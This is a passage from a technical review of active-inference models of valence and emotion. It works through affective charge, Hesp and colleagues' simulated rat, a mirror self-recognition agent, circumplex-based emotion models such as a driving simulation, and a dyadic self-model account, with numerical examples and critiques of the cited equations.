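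The change in γ also affects what the agent does next. If the rabbit carries its new γ from the table into a later choice with the same two values of G and no new evidence, it feeds with a probability of 0.91 after the quiet, 0.71 after the rustle and 0.67 after the fox. With a lower γ, the rabbit relies less on its forecasts, and any habits it had would count for more.

### The prey that knows it must flee

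When the fox appears, the rabbit becomes more certain about what to do, but its precision, γ, falls to about a third of what it was. Its favourite policy beforehand had a probability of 0.88, and its favourite afterwards has a probability of 0.998.

Hesp and colleagues use the case of a fleeing prey animal to separate valence from certainty about action. A terrified animal may be certain that it must run, but its confidence in the action model under which it expected to eat undisturbed has dropped. AC is negative because the evidence has driven the animal to a policy with a high G, however firmly it now holds to that policy. A theory that equated valence with certainty about action would assign this state positive valence.

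The fox would affect AC differently, however, if it entered the model through G instead of F. Sajid and colleagues point out that new outcomes also affect G, and through G the prior beliefs about policies. Seeing the fox could therefore raise the G of feeding, say from 1 to 11, and the rabbit's prior beliefs would then favour bolting almost completely. If F were the same for both policies, the rabbit's posterior beliefs would equal its prior beliefs, and AC would be exactly zero whether or not the fox appeared. Both averages in the formula use the same values of G, so AC reflects a shift of belief between policies but not a change in G itself. Calling it "a change in expected free energy" is therefore slightly misleading.

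Adding 100 to the G of both policies doesn't change AC, so AC doesn't reflect how bad the agent's options are as a group. An observation that fits every policy equally badly doesn't affect AC either. If F rose from (0, 0) to (5, 5), Joffily and Coricelli's formula would give the rabbit negative valence, but its AC would be zero. This insensitivity is a strength if the observation is an odd cloud, which shouldn't frighten a rabbit, but not if it is a sudden pain that no available policy would have avoided, which surely feels bad.

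### Evidence about valence

In Hesp and colleagues' model, valence is a higher-level hidden state, positive or negative, that the agent infers using AC as evidence. They do not claim that AC is itself valence. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) accurately describes valence as inferred "in part" from the mismatch between prior and posterior policy beliefs, since the inference also depends on what the agent already believed about its state.

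The distinction between AC and valence matters whenever the evidence and the prior disagree. Suppose an agent gives only a 0.1 probability to being in a positive state, and a positive AC is four times as likely in a positive state as in a negative one. After one positive AC, the probability of a positive state rises to 0.31. The agent still concludes that it is probably in a negative state, whereas it would feel good if AC were valence. Its conclusion is at least reminiscent of how a depressed person may take a compliment.

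Later authors often drop this step. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) reports that Hesp and colleagues define valence as the change in expected precision. That theory is simpler and perhaps defensible, but under it an agent cannot be wrong about its own valence. It also removes the effect of valence on precision. In Hesp and colleagues' model, the inferred valence state acts as a prior on precision, so an agent that infers it is in a bad state trusts its plans less before anything has gone wrong. They tested this with a simulated rat in a maze.

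*Consciousness in active inference* makes a much stronger claim than Hesp and colleagues do. It holds that phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a creature, depends on the creature's estimate of the precision of its own action model. On this view, incoming data mean something to a subject because they bear on how far it can trust its own actions. The claim requires such estimates at several levels of a hierarchy, so a program that updates a single γ wouldn't count as conscious. But the derivation above shows only how an agent should adjust a weight, and gives no reason to think that adding levels would produce experience.

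### Self-efficacy, self-esteem and desire

Several authors have since used affective charge to explain more familiar psychological ideas, though most of these proposals are conceptual. *Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) simulated how affect changes when an agent imagines future events.

A difficulty for all of them is that γ is a single number. If someone burns dinner, her affective charge is negative and her γ falls, but it would be odd for her to lose confidence in her driving as well. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (Krupnik, 2024) addresses this with self-efficacy, a term from social learning theory for a person's confidence that she can achieve what she wants. It proposes a hierarchy of such confidences, in which affective charge acts on all of them and the hierarchy determines how much each one changes.

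Krupnik's example is a person who runs for a bus. At the lowest level of the hierarchy, she needs confidence that her body can bear the effort. Above that come confidence in her running, confidence that this bus is worth catching, and confidence in her own judgement about what is worth doing. If the last of these is too low, she hesitates at the kerb even though her legs are fine and the bus is still there. Krupnik suggests that timing directs a general feeling to the right place in the hierarchy, because the neurons that signal affective charge would affect whichever policy's network was active at that moment. Slower, sustained activity of the same neurons would correspond to mood and set the baseline.

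The title of his paper describes a loop in which positive affect makes a person more confident in a policy, and a confident policy predicts a fall in free energy, which brings more positive affect. The formula for AC limits this loop, which might otherwise escalate into mania, because a higher γ concentrates the prior beliefs on the best policy and leaves less room for a further positive charge. The rabbit, for example, could gain only 0.04. Krupnik's own version is harder to assess. He describes affective charge as a change in the rate at which the agent reduces its prediction error, so that accelerating reduction feels good. This is closer to the theories of Van de Cruys and of Kiverstein and colleagues than to Hesp and colleagues' equation, which compares two averages at one moment and contains no rate.

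*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) addresses the problem of using a single number more directly, by giving an agent a separate confidence estimate for each partner. Evidence from one partner changes only that partner's estimate, which sets the policy precision for interactions with that partner. The signal comes from how probable the partner's response was under the agent's current model, instead of from policy beliefs. This is a sensible measure of whether to rely on the model, but a less sensible measure of valence, since an agent can accurately predict a partner who always cheats.

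The body is another possible source of confidence. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* takes up the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's proposal that physiological arousal responds to changes in expected uncertainty, so that the brain can track its uncertainty partly by monitoring the heart. Something other than arousal would still have to determine whether the valence is positive or negative.

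In *Feeling our place in the world*, Albarracin, Bouchard-Joly and colleagues (2024) start from an older theory that self-esteem is a "sociometer", an internal gauge of how far other people include or exclude a person. They treat self-esteem as a prediction of how well a person's model of herself will let her adapt to her social surroundings. Momentary self-esteem sits at a lower level of their model and changes with each piece of social feedback. Stable self-esteem sits at a higher level, along with valence, and sets the expectations for the lower level. The person compares her image of herself with an ideal made up of competence, conformity and physical attractiveness.

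Albarracin and colleagues repeat the equation for AC, but their text seems to swap the labels of the prior and posterior policy beliefs, which would reverse the sign in code that followed it literally. They also write that a positive charge indicates a low expected free energy, but it indicates only that the average expected free energy is lower than before. For example, a man with only bad options gets a positive charge when he learns that he is on the least bad one, but it would be strange to conclude that he thinks well of himself. Their two-level model might handle this, since lasting self-esteem needn't follow each charge, but they leave all simulations to future work.

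*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) takes up a more basic objection to active inference, about desire, from the philosopher Colin Klein. Predicting a state, even with great confidence, doesn't obviously explain why an agent would act to bring it about when it could simply revise the prediction. Krupnik replies by treating desire as a belief about affect. At the top of his hierarchy is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better, which the agent infers from its affective charge. Below it are desires for particular things. A person's raw desire for a candy is therefore about how she will feel, and the candy itself appears only lower in the hierarchy. Habits can bypass this hierarchy, which would explain how people can keep doing things they no longer want to do.

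Krupnik also accounts for people choosing to feel worse. A hungry man opens an empty fridge and decides to wait for lunch. Since his hunger will grow, he lowers his expectation and predicts a temporary drop in affective charge. This is a reasonable description of putting up with discomfort, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice will fit if raw desire can be an expectation of feeling better or, when circumstances require it, of feeling worse. Krupnik connects raw desire with the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in thinking about oneself. As a test, he proposes checking whether this network becomes active before a goal-directed desire and the burst of dopamine that goes with it, but he knows of no data showing this.

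## The simulated rat that infers its own valence

Most of the proposals built on affective charge have only been described in words, but the original came with a working program. Hesp and colleagues put a simulated rat in a maze where one arm holds food, the other gives a shock, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. The rat has to learn where the food is. After many trials in the same arm, the food moves, and the rat has to discover the change.

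On each trial the rat can check the cue before choosing an arm, or take the shortcut of going straight to one. As an invented example, suppose a trial has two steps and the rat stays in any arm it enters. In units of log preference, a step with food is worth 3, a step with a shock −3 and a step at the cue 0. Checking the cue first gives one step of food, for a total of 3. Going straight to an arm gives two steps of either food or shock, for an average total of 6(2p − 1), where p is the probability the rat assigns to the arm being right. The rat gains the same information from both policies, because both reveal where the food is. The shortcut therefore has the lower expected free energy, G, when p exceeds 0.75.

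Valence plays no part in that calculation. It affects only how closely the rat's choices follow the result.

### The two levels

The lower level of the program runs a single trial. It holds the rat's beliefs about where it is and where the food is, scores the policies and updates policy precision, γ. The upper level changes only between trials and holds two hidden states, the location of the food and the rat's valence, positive or negative. The rat observes neither directly, so it assigns probabilities to both.

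At the start of each trial, the upper level sets the lower level's prior belief about the food and its prior on γ. At the end, the lower level returns evidence about both. Without the upper level, the rat would have no belief about its own valence state to carry from one trial to the next.

### From valence to precision

β is 0.5 in the positive valence state, which makes γ 2.0, and 2.0 in the negative state, which makes γ 0.5. If the rat is unsure which state it is in, β is the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities. It is 1.25 when the states are equally likely and 1 when the positive state has a probability of two-thirds.

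In the invented maze, a rat with a p of 0.9 values the shortcut at 4.8 and checking the cue at 3. If those are its only options, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.97 when it is certain it is in a positive state and 0.71 when it is certain it is in a negative one.

Now suppose the food has just moved and the rat still believes with probability 0.9 that it is in the old arm. The shortcut leads to a shock, and the negative state raises the rat's chance of checking the cue from 0.03 to 0.29. Relying less on G helps the rat here because G is based on an outdated belief.

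The same distrust becomes a disadvantage once the belief is accurate. When p has fallen to 0.5, checking the cue is better than going straight to the old arm by 3 units. A rat in the positive state would then check with a probability of 0.998, but a rat in the negative state with a probability of only 0.82. Low confidence helps the rat only while its forecasts are wrong, so an agent of this kind needs to recover its confidence at roughly the right time.

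### From affective charge to valence

Affective charge (AC) provides the evidence about valence. The rat starts a trial with some value of β and ends it with β − AC. The upper level then works out how well a different starting value, the β that goes with valence state k, would have predicted what happened on the trial:

evidence for k = (βₖ / β) × (β − AC) / (βₖ − AC)

A result of 1 means that βₖ would have done as well as the β the rat started with, and a higher result means that βₖ would have done better. Statisticians call this comparison Bayesian model reduction, which scores a model with a different prior without rerunning it. The table applies the formula to a rat that starts with a β of 1. The rabbit received an AC of −1.76 when it saw the fox.

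| AC | Evidence for positive | Evidence for negative | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 4.0 to 1 for positive |
| +0.3 | 1.75 | 0.82 | 2.1 to 1 for positive |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | even |
| −0.3 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.4 to 1 for negative |
| −1.76 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 2.4 to 1 for negative |

Good news counts for more than bad news of the same size. For example, an AC of +0.3 is stronger evidence for the positive state than an AC of −0.3 is for the negative one. A trial can favour the negative state by at most 4 to 1, however bad it is, while a modest AC of +0.4 favours the positive state by that much. This partly offsets the asymmetry in AC itself, since a confident agent can have a large negative AC but only a small positive one.

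The formula fails when AC reaches 0.5, because βₖ − AC is then zero for the positive state. Above 0.5 the evidence becomes negative, which makes no sense. An AC of +0.6, for example, gives −2. The limit comes from the β of 0.5 assigned to the positive state. The rat's starting β doesn't affect the limit because it cancels out of the odds.

Some agents would never reach the limit. The rabbit, with two policies and a β of 1, could not get an AC above +0.24. An agent with five policies, one with a G of 1 and four with a G of 3, can reach a higher AC. If it starts with a β of 1 and no habits, conclusive evidence for the best policy gives an AC of +0.70 in a single update. Repeating the update until the values settle lowers this to about +0.33, because the higher γ makes the best policy less surprising. Anyone reusing the formula with more policies or stronger preferences should check that AC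 stays within range.

### One full cycle

The last part of the model is the rat's belief about how its valence state changes between trials. Bauermeister and Lanillos (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, reuse this part and give its values. A positive state has a 0.8 probability of staying positive on the next trial, and a negative state has a 0.7 probability of staying negative. Without any evidence, the rat would therefore settle on a 0.6 probability that its state was positive.

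Suppose the rat starts a trial with a β of 1, and so with odds of 2 to 1 that its state is positive.

1. An AC of +0.3 multiplies these odds by 2.1, which raises the probability of a positive state from 0.67 to 0.81.
2. The rat allows for a possible change of state before the next trial, which lowers the probability to 0.70.
3. The new β is 0.94, so the rat begins the next trial with a γ of 1.06.

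If AC had been −0.3, the probability would have fallen to 0.59 by the end of the trial and would still have rounded to 0.59 at the start of the next. The new γ would have been 0.90. The rat would have been a little less confident, but would still have inferred that its state was more likely positive than negative.

If every later trial also brought an AC of −0.3, the rat would consider the negative state more likely by the end of the third trial. But it would still start every new trial with a probability of at least 0.51 that its state was positive. Persistent, mildly negative AC values would therefore not make the rat start a trial believing that its state was probably negative, unless the designer changed the transition probabilities.

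### Sixty-four trials

Hesp and colleagues ran the rat for 64 trials and moved the food to the other arm after trial 32. At first the rat inferred that it was in a negative state, which they describe as anxiety. Around trial 12 it began to infer a positive state, which they describe as confidence, and around trial 16 it stopped checking the cue and started taking the shortcut.

After the food moved, the rat returned to the negative state. It took about 15 trials to get back to the positive state and about 22 to start taking the shortcut again. Both changes took longer than the first time, which makes sense because the rat now had to abandon a well-supported belief before forming the right one.

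Each time, the rat inferred a positive state a few trials before it took the shortcut. In the model, a positive state raises γ, so feeling confident could have made the rat bolder. But a rat that becomes surer where the food is will also come to prefer the shortcut without any effect of valence, as the threshold of 0.75 in the invented maze shows. Growing certainty about the food could therefore produce both changes, with valence crossing its threshold first.

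The simulation shows that the inference works. The rat was never told when its world had become unreliable, but its valence state turned negative after the food moved and positive once it had learned the new location. Hesp and colleagues claim face validity for the model, meaning that its behaviour looks right, and leave fitting it to behavioural and neural data for later work.

### The comparison agent

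To test whether the upper level helps, Hesp and colleagues also ran an agent without it. After the food moved, this agent was shocked in three further trials, then spent eight trials checking the cue without entering either arm. In those eight trials it avoided the shock but got no food, even though the cue showed where the food was.

The comparison agent lacked both upper-level states, the valence state and the belief about where the food was, so the result is weaker evidence that valence is useful than it looks. A task in which the food moves depends heavily on the belief about its location. An agent without that belief might adapt poorly even if someone set its γ to the ideal value on every trial.

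The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two upper-level states together help the rat recover. It doesn't show how much valence contributes. Showing that would require testing an agent that has the food-location state but lacks the valence state. Hesp and colleagues call the effect of removing the affective states subtler.

Some later descriptions leave this out. Bauermeister and Lanillos cite the simulation as evidence that an agent with affective states finds better and biologically more plausible plans than one without, and write that an agent without affective states cannot adapt quickly. The first claim may be true, but the comparison can't establish it. The second is too strong even as a description of the model, because an agent without affective states that kept its belief about the food could still revise that belief after a shock.

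Recovery time is also a questionable way to compare the two agents. The 15 trials are how long the rat took to infer a positive state again, and the comparison agent had no such state to recover. The amount of food each agent collected, or the number of shocks it received, would be a fairer measure.

### What the designers chose

The rat infers which valence state it is in, but it doesn't discover that there are two, or what each one implies. Hesp and colleagues fixed the values of β and gave the rat a bias towards positive states.

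These choices affect how the rat interprets the same event. With a β of 0.5 for the positive state, an AC of +0.2 favours that state by 1.5 to 1. A β of 0.25 would raise the ratio to 4.5 to 1, and the formula would then fail at an AC of 0.25. Stronger preferences also change the size of AC, because they widen the gaps in G.

None of this is unusual for a model of behaviour, but it limits what the timings mean, because with other settings the rat would presumably have turned positive at some trial other than 12. Results that would hold across a range of settings, such as the fall into a negative state after the food moves, are more interesting.

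Calling the two states valence is another choice. In the program, they are a prior for high precision and a prior for low precision, and renaming them "trust" and "distrust" would not change any of the results. The valence label depends on the argument that feeling good or bad is a judgement of how well one's action model is working, which the simulation assumes and does not test.

### An agent that looks in the mirror

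Bauermeister and Lanillos applied the same valence layer to the mirror test of self-recognition, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on an animal's face and then shows it a mirror. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to inspect the mark. Researchers later adapted the test for children, who begin to pass at around age two and tend to show embarrassment, shyness or puzzlement when they do. Earlier computational models of self-recognition had ignored these feelings, and Bauermeister and Lanillos wanted to explain them.

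Their agent has a happy, neutral or sad mood, which shows on its face. It can go to a mirror, a blank wall or a video of another person's face. Away from the mirror, the agent barely notices the signals from its own facial muscles. At the mirror, it must attend to them, and they become almost perfectly informative. The agent likes finding itself smiling or neutral and dislikes finding itself frowning.

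The upper level holds the valence state, as in the rat, and a belief about the agent's own mood. Bauermeister and Lanillos also vary how strongly this belief shapes what the agent expects of its face, which they call meta-awareness. Under their settings, a sad agent expects a frown with a probability of about 0.58 when meta-awareness is low and about 0.99 when it is high.

They ran the agent for eight trials in each condition. It was sad at the start of both, and knew it.

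With low meta-awareness, the agent first went to the video. Watching another face weakened its expectation about its own, so it tried the mirror next. It saw itself frown, and its valence dropped. It went back to the video, where its valence recovered somewhat and its true mood changed to neutral. When it returned to the mirror, its valence rose further, and it spent the remaining trials smiling at itself.

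With high meta-awareness, the agent avoided the mirror for longer. When it finally went to the mirror, it saw the frown it had been avoiding, and its valence dropped in the same way. It then became so confident that it was sad that it failed to detect when its mood improved. Bauermeister and Lanillos compare the agent's avoidance of the mirror to that of patients whose bodies have been changed by surgery.

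In the second run, an agent that knows its own mood well makes better short-term choices because it avoids a sight it won't like, but it also misses the evidence that would correct it. This vicious circle is familiar from anxiety and low self-esteem. The model produces it from a strong prior and a preference, and would probably do so without a valence layer, since G alone is enough to keep a sad agent away from the mirror.

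The agent ends the first run happy largely because of a rule the designers wrote. Its true mood changes only when the probability of a positive valence state has shifted by at least 15 percentage points. The mood then becomes happy if the probability is above 70 per cent, sad if it is below 30 per cent, and neutral otherwise. Bauermeister and Lanillos call these decisions arbitrary. The rule creates a loop in which rising valence makes the agent happier, a happier agent sees a face it likes, and seeing that face raises its valence again.

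They interpret the drop in valence as a response to learning something unexpected about oneself, and add that it doesn't directly depend on whether the agent is sad or happy. But in their first run, the agent's valence went up when it later learned that its mood had improved, which was also news about itself. This suggests that the sign depends on whether the news makes the agent's plan look better or worse, as it should if AC is the evidence. In this model, going to the mirror looks like a bad plan after a frown and a good one after a smile.

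That weakens the comparison with toddlers. The agent feels bad because it sees a frown, but nothing suggests that two-year-olds are embarrassed because they look sad. The agent also knows from the start that a mirror will show it its own face, which a child taking the test has to work out. Bauermeister and Lanillos acknowledge that they don't model how self-knowledge first arises. They suggest that a child's discomfort might come from suddenly doubting her usual policy of playing with the other child in the mirror. The valence layer could represent this doubt naturally, but they did not simulate it.

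Bauermeister (2022), in an earlier bachelor's thesis with the same title, is more open about the model's limits. He sees no reason to think that such simplifications accurately capture the emotions of living beings, but he defends the model as a way to raise questions even if it doesn't simulate self-awareness. He also suggests giving the agent mental actions, such as deciding what kind of person to be, each with its own confidence and valence. He thinks this might help model alienation, which some researchers believe is what the child at the mirror really feels.

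### Feelings about imagined events

The rat and the mirror agent change their valence after something happens to them. People also feel bad about things that haven't happened and probably never will. *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, by Hesp and colleagues, extends the model to these feelings.

An ordinary active inference agent predicts what it will observe if it follows a policy. A "sophisticated" agent, in the technical sense used here, also predicts what it would come to believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. For example, the rat could predict that if it checked the cue and the cue pointed left, it would believe the food was on the left and go there.

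This turns planning into a tree search. Each action branches into the observations that might follow it, each observation leads to new beliefs, and those beliefs lead to further actions. The agent scores a branch by adding the expected free energy of the next step to the average score of everything that could follow, and it also takes into account what it would learn along the way. Hesp and colleagues combined this search with an upper level like the rat's, so the agent's affective state can change in response to what it finds in the tree, before it takes any action.

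They report that the agent reproduces rumination, in which a person goes over a situation until some unlikely but frightening possibility comes to mind. Tree search offers a natural explanation. A traveller who thinks one step ahead about tomorrow's flight considers the taxi and the queue at security. As she searches further, she reaches less likely branches, some of them terrible. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.001 and a G of 500. It adds 0.5 to the average G of flying, but only if her search gets that far. She may therefore feel worse the longer she thinks, though she has learned nothing new about the flight.

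The same example suggests why it might be hard to stop. A careful planner should usually look further ahead, and she can't tell in advance which branches will be useful. An agent that cut off every unpleasant branch would be calmer, but it would sometimes walk into a danger it could have foreseen.

Hesp and colleagues present the anxiety result as a proof of concept that certain hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before a run, can produce the pattern. The result shows that the model can represent anxiety caused by imagination, but not that anxious people's brains have those settings or that other models of planning couldn't reproduce rumination equally well. A reward-maximizing agent that searches a tree of possible futures would also find rare disasters if it searched far enough.

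### A creature with two needs

In all of these agents, valence concerns confidence in policies. In *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, Timmer (2024) instead built an agent on Mark Solms's theory, in which valence concerns the precision of signals about the body's needs. Rising precision counts as pleasant and falling precision as unpleasant.

The agent, a microscopic animal called Hydar, needs food and a comfortable temperature. It senses both its body and its surroundings. Each signal has its own precision, which determines how much weight its prediction error gets, and Hydar adjusts that precision in whatever direction lowers free energy. In one simulation, the two needs conflicted. In another, Timmer added noise first to one external sensor and then to the other, and Hydar's estimates closely matched the added noise combined with the remaining prediction error.

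Hydar has a separate precision for each need, so it can be doing well for food and badly for warmth at the same time. The rat cannot, because it has a single γ for everything. But Hydar has no counterpart to the rat's two-valued valence state, so it cannot be wrong about its own valence in the way the rat can.

The definition also has trouble with urgent needs. Greater precision gives a need more weight, so a hunger signal that becomes more precise will tend to take over the animal's behaviour. On Solms's account, that same increase in precision counts as pleasure, so a starving animal whose hunger signal is becoming more precise would feel good in that respect, unless something else in the model offsets this. Timmer also describes moving away from a preferred bodily state as negative, but that depends on the size of the error, whereas the computational definition depends on its precision,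 and the two can assign opposite valences to the same change.

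## Valence as the gap between achieved and expected value

A hungry rat that finds food has got what it wanted, yet none of the definitions so far ties valence directly to that. In *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues proposed something simpler. Valence is how much the agent prefers what it now observes, minus how much it expected to:

V = ln P(o | C) − E[ln P(o | C)]

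C stands for the agent's preferences. The first term, called utility, is the log preference for the actual observation. The second is the average log preference over the observations the agent predicted one step earlier, given the policy it was following.

With preferences of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for an empty arm, the rat's utilities are −0.11 and −2.30. If it thinks both outcomes are equally likely, its expected utility is −1.20, so finding food gives a valence of +1.10 and finding an empty arm gives −1.10. If it is certain it will find food, finding food gives a valence of zero and finding an empty arm gives −2.20.

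This definition handles two cases that the earlier ones handle poorly. In the first, a gambler with the same preferences has been on a losing streak and expects to win with a probability of only 0.1. A win has a valence of +1.98 and a loss −0.22, whereas Joffily and Coricelli's formula gives the win negative valence. In the second, the agent feels a sudden pain that no policy could have avoided. The pain has negative valence under this definition because the agent prefers to be without it, but it leaves affective charge at zero.

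Pattisapu and colleagues note that valence in their account resembles a reward prediction error, but their formula has no term for predicted future reward. This matters when a reliable light signals to the rat that food is on the left. If the rat has no preference about lights, seeing one has no valence. Eating the food then has a valence of only +0.04, because the rat was already 98 per cent sure of getting it. Under this formula, the rat gets almost no pleasure from either learning that it will eat or eating.

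### From two numbers to named emotions

Pattisapu and colleagues think earlier active inference theories neglected arousal, which they define as the entropy of the agent's beliefs about hidden states after an observation. An agent that has no idea what is going on is highly aroused, and one that is sure is not. (They also report Joffily and Coricelli's learning rule backwards, writing that happiness should speed learning up.)

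They then place each pair of values on the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, a circle with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. A point's distance from the centre represents the emotion's intensity, and its angle determines which emotion it is. Anger is at the upper left, depression at the lower left and relaxation at the lower right. An agent with neutral valence is alert if its arousal is high and calm if it is low.

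Entropy is never negative, so without rescaling no agent could land in the lower half of the circle. Pattisapu and colleagues therefore normalize arousal, and the choice of midpoint affects which emotion a given entropy maps to. Their formula for the angle, arctan(A/V), gives the same result for an angry agent (V = −1, A = 1) as for a relaxed one (V = 1, A = −1), so a program also has to check the signs of V and A.

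The rat at the junction, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, has an arousal of 0.50 out of a possible 0.69. Finding the left arm empty gives it a valence of −1.73 but lowers its arousal to 0.27, because it is now fairly confident that the food is on the right. With the arousal midpoint set at half the maximum, the rat would be sad rather than angry.

### Searching for a lost object

To test the scheme, Pattisapu and colleagues simulated an agent looking for an object, much as a person looks for a lost wallet. The agent moves around a network of connected locations and wants to see the object. If it is in the right place, it sees the object with a probability of 0.95. They ran five scenarios:

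| Object | Agent's belief at the start | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No idea where it is | Alert, then calm |
| Present | Confident and right | Calm, then calmer |
| Present | Confident and wrong | Calm, angry, less and less alert, relaxed, calm |
| Absent | It may not be here | Alert, then calm |
| Absent | It must be here somewhere | Alert, then back and forth between anger and depression |

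The last two agents differ only in whether their models allow for the object being absent. A hypothetical search of five places shows why this matters so much. Each agent initially treats all the possibilities in its model as equally likely, the preferences are again 0.9 and 0.1, and every place turns out to be empty.

| Search | Valence, "must be here" | Arousal | Valence, "may not be here" | Arousal |
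|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | −0.42 | 1.44 | −0.35 | 1.65 |
| Place 2 | −0.52 | 1.23 | −0.41 | 1.48 |
| Place 3 | −0.67 | 0.97 | −0.51 | 1.29 |
| Place 4 | −0.97 | 0.68 | −0.66 | 1.06 |
| Place 5 | −1.74 | 1.61 | −0.95 | 0.82 |
| Place 1 again | −0.42 | 1.44 | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The agent that is certain the object is present becomes more confident in each remaining place as it searches, so each failure produces a more negative valence than the last. After the fifth failure, it considers all the places equally likely again and starts over. By then the other agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the object being absent, so further failures barely affect its valence. If the midpoint of arousal is set at half the maximum, the first agent is classed as depressed after the fourth place and angry after the fifth. The depressed label is a little odd, because the agent is then at its most confident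 about where to look next.

Under this definition, an agent that correctly predicts what it will see has a valence of zero. The agents' return to neutral valence therefore doesn't require a capacity for emotional regulation, though Pattisapu and colleagues suggest it may show one. The agents' emotions also don't affect their actions. Pattisapu and colleagues didn't compare the results with human data and instead rely on the emotions looking plausible.

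### A driver and a car that breaks the rules

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition, previously used on a network of locations, to a road, where position and speed vary continuously. The simulated driver predicts several steps ahead. It assumes that other cars tend to keep their speed and direction and obey the rules, but drops the assumption about rules once a car clearly breaks them. To mimic human reaction times, it changes its policy only after enough surprise has built up.

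The formula for valence in the driving task differs from the one in the search task in three ways. First, it is divided by the length of a time step, because steps on the road have a definite duration and steps in the search don't. Suppose a driver's prospects worsen steadily by 6 units a second. Achieved value falls short of expected value by 0.6 at each step if steps last 0.1 seconds, and by 1.2 if they last 0.2 seconds, although the drive is the same. Dividing by the step length gives a valence of −6 in both cases. The correction works less well for sudden events. If a child runs into the road and the driver's prospects drop by 6 at once, valence is −60 with the shorter step and −30 with the longer one.

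They also averaged the expected value over the driver's last five policies. The program represents the driver's beliefs with a random sample of possible situations, so two forecasts of the same scene can differ by chance, and averaging reduces this variation. The average includes only the moments that all five forecasts cover.

The final version counts the predicted future as well as the present. The achieved value combines the current situation with what the driver now predicts under the policy it is still following. Policies it has considered but not adopted don't affect this value. Under this version, a rat would feel good as soon as it saw the light, because its forecast would have improved.

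Schumann and colleagues had to change the measure of arousal more, replacing entropy over positions with uncertainty about whether there will be a collision. The driver perceives a nearby car more precisely than a distant one, so entropy over positions would make a car about to hit the driver less arousing than one far down the road. With the new measure, a collision probability of 0.01 produces 8 per cent of the maximum arousal, 0.1 produces 47 per cent, and 0.5 produces the maximum. Arousal then falls as a collision becomes more certain, returning to 47 per cent at 0.9.

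Each of the two scenarios was simulated 128 times, and the other car broke the rules in half of the runs. In one scenario, adapted from a driving-simulator study, two cars approach each other at 40 miles per hour, starting 200 metres apart. When the oncoming car stayed in its lane, the driver's arousal rose a little and then fell, and its valence became positive as the danger passed. When the oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane, valence fell and arousal climbed. In one such run, the driver braked and swerved after 3.4 seconds, arousal peaked at 3.8 seconds, and a second correction at 4.6 seconds cleared the danger. The driver's position on the circumplex moved from anger to relaxation.

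In the other scenario, the driver had priority at a crossroads. If the other car gave way, the driver stayed calm because everything happened as it expected. If the other car kept coming, the driver became angry, then sad after braking, and relaxed once it had avoided a crash. In some runs, the driver braked too late and hit the other car, and its sadness turned to depression.

The crash exposes a weakness in both measures. Arousal fell just before impact because the driver had become certain it would crash. Schumann and colleagues explain that the model leaves out uncertainty about how bad the crash will be, which would probably keep a real driver's arousal high. Even so, the example suggests that entropy is a poor measure of arousal when an agent is sure something terrible is about to happen. Valence rose before the crash because the driver now expected a slow collision instead of a fast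 one. Schumann and colleagues find this rise reasonable, and it is reasonable as a comparison with the earlier forecast, but few people would feel better at that moment.

They did not compare the simulated emotions with human data, though they cite earlier studies which found that drivers get angry when others break the rules. This is weak support, because fear is also unpleasant and high in arousal, and seems at least as likely when a car swerves into one's lane. They also concede that the model captures only short-term disappointments. A simulated driver stuck in a traffic jam soon predicts the jam accurately, so its valence returns to zero, while a person who had expected a smooth journey may stay annoyed for an hour. Emotion does not affect behaviour in this model, as in the search model.

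### Two people and their self-models

People care more about some failed predictions than others, especially predictions about themselves. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, made this the basis of a model of two people interacting. Each person has a model of herself and a model of the other, and valence reflects how well her self-model is holding up:

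V = α × (self-prediction error) × (self-relevance) + β × (carried-over valence)

The error is the difference between the state she expected to be in and the state she is in. Self-relevance is how much the situation bears on her sense of who she is, an idea Hinrichs and colleagues take from Jiang and Luo. The last term carries over feelings from the previous moment and from similar past episodes, so it works somewhat like mood.

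Suppose a woman tells a joke and nobody laughs, which produces an error of −2. If α is 0.5, β is 0.6 and her carried-over valence is +1, her new valence is +0.5 if being funny hardly matters to her (a relevance of 0.1) and −0.3 if it matters a lot (0.9).

The example works only if the error can be negative, but a later equation in the same paper uses the error's absolute value. If the error and both weights were positive, every surprise about oneself would raise valence. The formula for "realized" valence averages log probabilities, which are never above zero for discrete outcomes, so realized valence could never be positive, even though the text describes positive valence as a sign of a smooth interaction. Anyone simulating the model would have to fix both equations first.

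In Hinrichs and colleagues' model, valence affects which policy a person chooses. Negative valence makes her less likely to carry on as she is and more likely to try to repair the interaction or withdraw. They also propose detecting ruptures in an interaction by recording both people's brain activity and tracking changes in the shape of the network that connects the two brains. They report no simulations or recordings, so their paper offers a research plan rather than evidence for their definition of valence.

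### The moment of insight

*Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) presents a model of insight that doesn't include valence, although solving a puzzle suddenly usually feels good. The model tracks policy precision, γ, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Doulfoukar and colleagues interpret these as confidence and felt surprise, neither of which is a measure of pleasure.

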